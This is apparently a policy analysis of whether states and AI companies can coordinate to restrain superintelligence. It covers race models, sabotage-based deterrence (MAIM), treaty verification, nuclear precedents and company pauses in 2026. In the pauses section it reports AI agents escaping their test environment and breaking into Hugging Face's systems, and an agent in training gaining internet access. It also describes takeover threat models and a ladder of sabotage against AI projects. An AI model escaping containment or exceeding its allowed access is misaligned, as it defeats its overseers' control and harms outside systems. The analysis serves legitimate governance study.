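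A leader's incentives may also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues mention American presidential elections, which give the ruling party a reason to make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. Elections could favour either racing or restraint, since voters may punish a president who falls behind China or one who takes a risk that frightens them.

Disagreement about the risk is probably a bigger obstacle. Suppose A believes the risk is 15%, B believes it is 5%, and both accept the values in the first two tables. A would keep an agreement if B did, but B expects to gain 50 by building alone. A knows this, so it builds too. Whether restraint is possible therefore depends on the state with the lower estimate of the risk. To change B's decision, A could persuade it that the risk is higher, or offer a reward or threaten a penalty worth more than 50 to B, half the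 value of the prize.

Two equally worried governments may still fail to agree if neither knows what the other believes. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions. The problem matters in practice because each government has reason to exaggerate its fear if it hopes the other will slow down first.

Trust is harder when more countries are involved. If a country has five potential rivals and is 90% sure that each will hold back, independently of the others, it can be only 59% sure that all of them will. That is below the 63% it needs in the example with a 15% risk. Few countries could build a superintelligence now, but the number may grow as the technology becomes cheaper.

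The trailing state may also choose to race despite the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The trailing state then has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, the trailing state will keep to a mutual pause only if the catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times for two equal states.

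A share of the benefits would reduce this temptation. If the laggard could count on 30% of the value of winning even after a safe defeat, its threshold would fall from 3.6 to 2.2. Tan similarly proposes a "windfall clause" that would oblige the winner to share its gains. In his model, an equal split removes the reason to race. But the laggard would have to trust the winner to share its gains once the winner was strong enough to refuse.

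## Whether fear of a rival's advantage helps to enforce restraint

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to build one first or try to stop the rival. The more it would lose if the rival succeeded, the more it should be willing to sacrifice to prevent that. People who think superintelligence is too valuable to forgo mostly consider the first response, building one first.

Higher stakes make states more willing to enforce restraint, but they also require enforcement to work more reliably. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, where the risk of losing control was 5%, a country that builds alone can expect 50 and its rival −140. The rival should therefore be willing to lose up to 140 if doing so is certain to stop the builder. If the prize and the harm from being dominated both double, stopping the builder is worth up to 235, but the builder can now expect 145. Suppose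 the builder loses 50 if its project is successfully sabotaged. The threat of sabotage then deters it in the first case if sabotage has more than a 50% chance of working, and in the second only if the chance is above 74%.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this willingness to stop a rival. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which any attack would bring ruinous retaliation. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals disable the project before it is finished, so a state that foresees this has little reason to start. Rivals have a motive to act whether they expect the builder to keep control of the AI and dominate them or to lose control and endanger everyone.

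The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or degrade the training of a model. Training is so unpredictable that the developer might blame bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

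They also think a state could not protect its project. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want states to agree not to build such fortifications, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers open to retaliation. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

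MAIM would delay superintelligence without requiring anyone to forgo it. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, with no treaty needed, but they don't intend the standoff to last for decades. Ordinary commercial AI could continue, and a state that wanted to go further would have reason to accept inspections so that its rivals would not attack.

### An enforced treaty

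The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a treaty banning superintelligence, enforced by strict monitoring and, as a last resort, military action by the signatories. It argues that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. The signatories would state clearly in advance when they would use force, to reduce the chance that a state miscalculates.

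Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would fear the other's secret work. This is a good objection to a moratorium without inspections or force, but the companion proposes one with both. The main difference between the two proposals is who decides when to act. Under MAIM, each state judges for itself whether a rival's project is intolerable, while under a treaty, states would agree on a common rule and inspectors would check compliance.

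The inspectors would still need someone to act on their findings. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto either step. A superintelligence treaty on the same pattern could therefore be enforced against a smaller state but not against the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence. If one of them cheated, the other would have to decide whether to attack it, as under MAIM.

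### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Governments have taken risks to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would supply plutonium for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Instead, it turned to enriching uranium in secret, with far more people and money. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or gave Saddam Hussein a reason to hurry. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had hidden its progress from American intelligence. It dismantled the programme only after losing that war.

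Iran has faced most of the steps on the MAIM ladder. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and UN sanctions followed. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The time it would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and brought back its sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but Wasil and colleagues say it complied less and less as the sanctions tightened.

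In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The strikes did heavy damage, but American estimates of how long they delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and at the end of the year inspectors still could not account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban. It is a good precedent for the willingness to use force, but the results are less encouraging. Force delayed the programmes in both countries and made them harder to inspect. For superintelligence, a delay might be more useful, because safety researchers could use the time.

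A bigger problem with the precedent is that neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States carried out neither attack, even though it was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949. Governments that feared a rival's weapon have attacked weaker countries much more readily than they have attacked great powers.

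### How deterrence by sabotage could fail

Progress towards superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, may be hard to see from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss the signs of a rival's breakthrough, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it. As a past example of the second mistake, James Lewis of the think tank CEPA cites the United States' mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link to banned weapons.

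States would also have to decide what justifies an attack. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains that red lines are awkward because a rival can safely go right up to a precise line but can't be sure where a vague one lies. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines in the past decade. A line for AI would be especially hard to draw if capabilities rose gradually, because each new model would be only a little more alarming than the last.

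An attack might also start a war. Katzke and Futerman think a state that was falling behind might judge a limited strike on data centres less dangerous than letting its rival finish, because it would not expect nuclear retaliation. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up fighting. Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI projects in return might not deter it. Mueller compares the attacker to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take a queen. Covert attacks are even harder to deter because the attacker may expect to escape blame, though an attack subtle enough to hide may do less damage.

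Some rivals may not want to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state that expects to win the race has little reason to risk a war by sabotaging its competitor. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can and then use the technology more effectively. Sabotage would destroy the work China hoped to copy. Tighter security would protect the leader's research, but rivals that can't keep up by stealing it have more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the American laboratories could therefore increase the danger of a strike.

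Hendrycks and colleagues may also overestimate how easy sabotage would be. Hackers might well ruin a single training run, but Mueller notes that the American AI industry is too large and varied to cripple easily. Its owners and the government have strong reasons to make it even more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller recommend doing so to discourage attacks, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience and mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so it would weaken if states took this advice.

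Doubts that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage also weaken the threat to stop a rival from building it. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a state has less need to build one but also less need to stop others from doing so.

### Why a larger prize demands closer inspection

Coe and Vaynman study a state that has promised not to arm and could secretly break its promise. In their model, cheating costs k in each period and has a probability λ of producing the weapon. If the cheating fails, the other side still detects it with probability τ. The agreement is worth S to the state, which loses it if the other side catches it or if the weapon appears. Getting the weapon is worth G more than being punished for trying. If the future counts as much as the present, cheating doesn't pay when

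(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

For example, suppose that a year of cheating costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and that the agreement is worth 10. If the weapon is worth 50, inspectors need a 33% chance of catching an attempt to deter cheating. If it is worth 80, they need a 67% chance. The required chance also rises if the weapon can be built faster. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a ban on superintelligence would need closer monitoring than the arms control of the 1980s. Coe and Vaynman likewise conclude that a limit of zero nuclear weapons requires closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

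But they also find that the temptation to cheat doesn't rule out an agreement, however large the prize, if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating. With perfect monitoring, the other side would know at once if a state cheated and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime.

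In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms agreements fail when the inspections needed to catch cheating also expose other secrets. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security. The great powers could limit battleships in the 1920s because large warships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. France would not limit armies or air forces without inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

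Iraq in the 1990s faced a harsher version of the trade-off. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces and question staff of the office that hid his weapons programmes. But the same office protected him from assassination, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

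Careful design can reduce the trade-off between verifying a treaty and protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At a missile factory, the Americans could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without learning the design of the permitted ones.

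### Whether inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project

In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this trade-off to AI. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely if the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will learn more secrets in doing so if the technology is deeply integrated. AI has both problems, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control.

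They therefore reject the popular idea of an IAEA for AI. Nuclear power has its own facilities, so an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who checked a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

Vaynman and Volpe allow that policy can make a technology's military uses easier to distinguish from its civilian ones. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and nuclear missiles from similar pads. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos for protection, which also made them easy to tell apart from civilian rockets. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to require distinct hardware or hidden markers in military AI. These requirements could help with limits on particular weapons, but they would not stop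 anyone from building a superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman accept that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but they think superintelligence is different. One reason is that no army or business depends on it yet. Another is that building it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see. A ban would also cover both civilian and military projects, so inspectors would only have to tell forbidden projects from permitted ones, without working out what a superintelligence was for.

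That may still be difficult. Companies train and run commercial AI on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings, so satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors would have to look inside, where they might learn commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, like the sensor at the missile factory. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

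Katzke and Futerman, like Miotti, concede that better algorithms could make control harder, and they add that developers might learn to spread training across many sites. Algorithms are already improving quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres would miss it, and one that lowered its limit every year would bring more and more ordinary businesses under inspection.

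Katzke and Futerman answer that verification can work even if it is far from perfect, because a state that fears superintelligence enough needs only moderate confidence that its rival is complying. This is a fair answer as long as a forbidden project needs a data centre that is easy to spot. An agreement would therefore be easier to check if states made it soon, and inspectors would need better methods before hidden projects became practical.

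## What leaders and companies do when the prize and the risk conflict

Premise 4 holds that decision-makers consider the risk of catastrophe too low or too doubtful to justify giving up the prize. This can be tested against what they said and did in 2026. The heads of two leading AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more. In the earlier example, a risk above 10% makes mutual restraint rational if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good. AI companies have paused some of their work for days or weeks, but no leading company has given up building more capable systems.

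### Beliefs about the risk

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15% of those invited, 2,778 people, replied. In several questions, they were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Roussel and colleagues, who used the survey to choose the 15% risk in their model, report that 38–51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the probability at 10% or more. The share was highest for the question about disasters caused by a failure to control AI.

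The people who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't, and they answered before AI could do much of what it does now. Roussel and colleagues also note that the median forecast for extinction alone is often only about 5%.

The American public is worried too. A Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, however, so these polls don't measure how many voters would accept lower incomes or a smaller military lead in exchange for safety.

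Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said only that the risk is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

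Researchers like Hubinger and Coxon can protest or leave, but company heads decide what to train, and only governments can stop every company at once. The American government is the least worried of these groups. President Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). He said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told an interviewer that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

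China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a speech, but that is weak evidence of what he would give up to avoid it. He and Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and the two governments are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents.

Premise 4 therefore describes the Trump administration fairly well but describes Amodei and Musk badly, because they say the risk from AI is large and build it anyway.

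### What each act of restraint cost

This list covers the main acts of restraint by AI companies in the second half of 2026, roughly in order of how much each company gave up, starting with the least.

| Action | What the companies gave up | Duration | Did rivals join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge on human control (November) | Nothing yet | No end date | None has adopted it |
| Paris Call (November) | Some secrecy about tests and incidents | No deadlines | Ten companies, but not Google or Meta |
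| White House accord (September) | The cost of safety teams and outside auditors | First deadline 31 December | Six companies |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | No matching pause announced |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic's delay (November) | An earlier start on its next model | At least six weeks | No matching delay announced |

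OpenAI's conditional pledge to forgo superintelligence is the strongest statement of the six. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

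The promise doesn't require OpenAI to do anything until its leaders decide that they can't keep control, and for now only they make that judgment. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the same post as the promise, *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

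### How to measure a limit

Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in November and published the company's results since GPT-3.5.

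In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf. He published Anthropic's results and offered to collaborate, but explained why perplexity would make a poor limit. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Perplexity measures only the effect of the first stage. A limit based on it would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Something similar happened after 1922, when the naval powers limited their battleships and then competed in building cruisers.

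This exchange is more useful than the pledge, because companies rarely publish such data and an agreement would need a shared measure. But they are still discussing what to measure and haven't begun to negotiate a limit on capability.

### Voluntary commitments

Trump and the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors and safety teams cost little compared with what these companies spend on AI.

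The Paris Call of 9 November is less demanding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. It sets no common limit on risk, and the United States and China did not sign it.

Anthropic has gone further by inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company with employee-like access. The evaluation group METR published the first results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between outside scrutiny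 and secrecy in arms control between states.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI's interruptions began after a group of its AI agents escaped their test environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work and slowing down Astra, its next model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was also moving resources into safety.

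By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed its fear that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, as its *Path to Astra* explains. The company added stronger safeguards and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first raising the alarm. The release may have been reasonable if the safeguards work, but OpenAI responded to the danger by changing how it sold the model rather than by withholding it.

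The autumn pause, from 20 September to 1 October, affected more of OpenAI's research. It began after an AI agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training and testing its latest models but kept ChatGPT and its paid service for developers running. The company also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

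Altman and Brockman say the autumn pause came "at a real competitive cost". Sales continued, but the pause took eleven days of research time, which is 3% of a year, or about an eighth of a three-month lead.

Anthropic's delay was longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the model safer and protect it better against theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 employees are also moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

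*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6–12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12–23% of the lead over Chinese models. Anthropic took that risk without any promise that its rivals would wait.

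Yet Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR finding reported by AP (2026). Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at double speed would bring 77% more progress than a year at the old speed.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

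Governments have acted more abruptly. Miotti recounts that when Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. The restriction was temporary and affected the use of finished models. It shows that an administration opposed to slowing down will still cut off a valuable product when it sees a threat to national security, at least if the immediate cost falls on one company.

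### Why people who fear a catastrophe still build

A company's owners collect much of the gain from advanced AI, while everyone shares the danger. Suppose that building a system earns $1 trillion, which a million shareholders and employees divide equally, and adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of death. Each of them gains $1 million. If a year of life is worth $250,000, as in Jones's model, and each has 40 years left, the extra risk is equivalent to losing $100,000, so building the system looks well worth it to them. But eight billion people bear the same risk, and their total loss is $800 trillion. Even if a year of life were worth only a tenth as much, the total loss would be 80 times the gain.

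This explains the behaviour of investors and employees better than that of founders. Very rich people gain little from more money, so by Jones's reasoning they should accept less risk for it than anyone else. Other motives probably matter more to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years.

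Each builder may also believe it is the safest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that he founded Anthropic to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. He expected competitors to copy its safety methods, partly to attract employees who cared about them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

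Two companies can each believe that joining the race would make it safer. If each puts its own risk of catastrophe at 10% and its rival's at 20%, each will think that joining a race it has an even chance of winning cuts the total risk from 20% to 15%. At most one of them can be right. If both would run a 20% risk, joining doesn't reduce the total risk, and the added competition may increase it.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that companies should police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that is ahead may favour a slowdown partly to preserve its lead. But that can't fully explain the support for Amodei's proposal, since Altman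 and Musk also welcomed it.

Investors also make it harder for companies to hold back, though perhaps less than one might expect. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Its public shareholders have almost no control over the company, so the pressure not to delay comes mainly from its need to keep raising money and from customers' freedom to go elsewhere. A longer delay would put the company under much more pressure.

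Companies take more legal risk by slowing down together than by slowing down alone. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products, and a slowdown agreed among rivals could look like such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

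The law is a smaller obstacle than the lawsuit may suggest. A company can legally slow down alone, and a government could require a joint slowdown. Pachocki also proposes that each company adopt the common limits individually, which might be easier to defend than a contract between them.

A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence regardless may race even if it would prefer that nobody built it, so none of this proves that company leaders value the prize more than they fear the catastrophe. Curi and colleagues report that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone, and want governments and others to impose restraint on everyone. Anthropic likewise expects its pace to change if companies coordinate, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

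Such appeals are consistent with either a stag hunt, in which each company would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would press ahead anyway. The companies' conduct could show which game they are in only if they had that assurance, and nobody has yet given it to them. What their lobbyists do would be some evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator sceptical of the appeals, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

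### How quickly positions changed in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders held almost exactly the view that superintelligence is too valuable to stop. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits were so large, the cost was falling and more people were trying to build it. They thought that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman didn't withdraw those practical objections in their 2026 pledge, but they accepted that never building superintelligence could be the right choice.

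Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January he cited the "incredible economic and military value of the technology" as a reason authoritarian countries would not agree to stop. Quartz took his essay to mean that the prize was too attractive to trust anyone in the race to slow it. By June he wanted the government to require safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, and in November he delayed Anthropic's next model.

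He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made "little sense", because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful once developers have powerful systems to study. Amodei's reasoning also suggests that refusing a pause in 2023 was poor evidence that the same people would always refuse one.

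In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already called for restraint. Dean Ball, who had objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, now works at OpenAI and writes that a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". Miotti reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits, up to a ban. These lawmakers have little direct power over companies in the United States.

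Most of this movement has been towards slowing down, and very little towards stopping. When Altman endorsed independent audits and shared standards in September, he added that pacing did not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it is possible to build it safely. He also says that if Anthropic came to believe it could not be built safely, "we would stop".

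The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, yet it helped bring about OpenAI's first pause and Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown. Chernobyl and the ozone hole also led to restraint soon after they frightened the public. A more serious AI accident might persuade companies and governments to give up much more than a few weeks of development, provided people were still able to respond.
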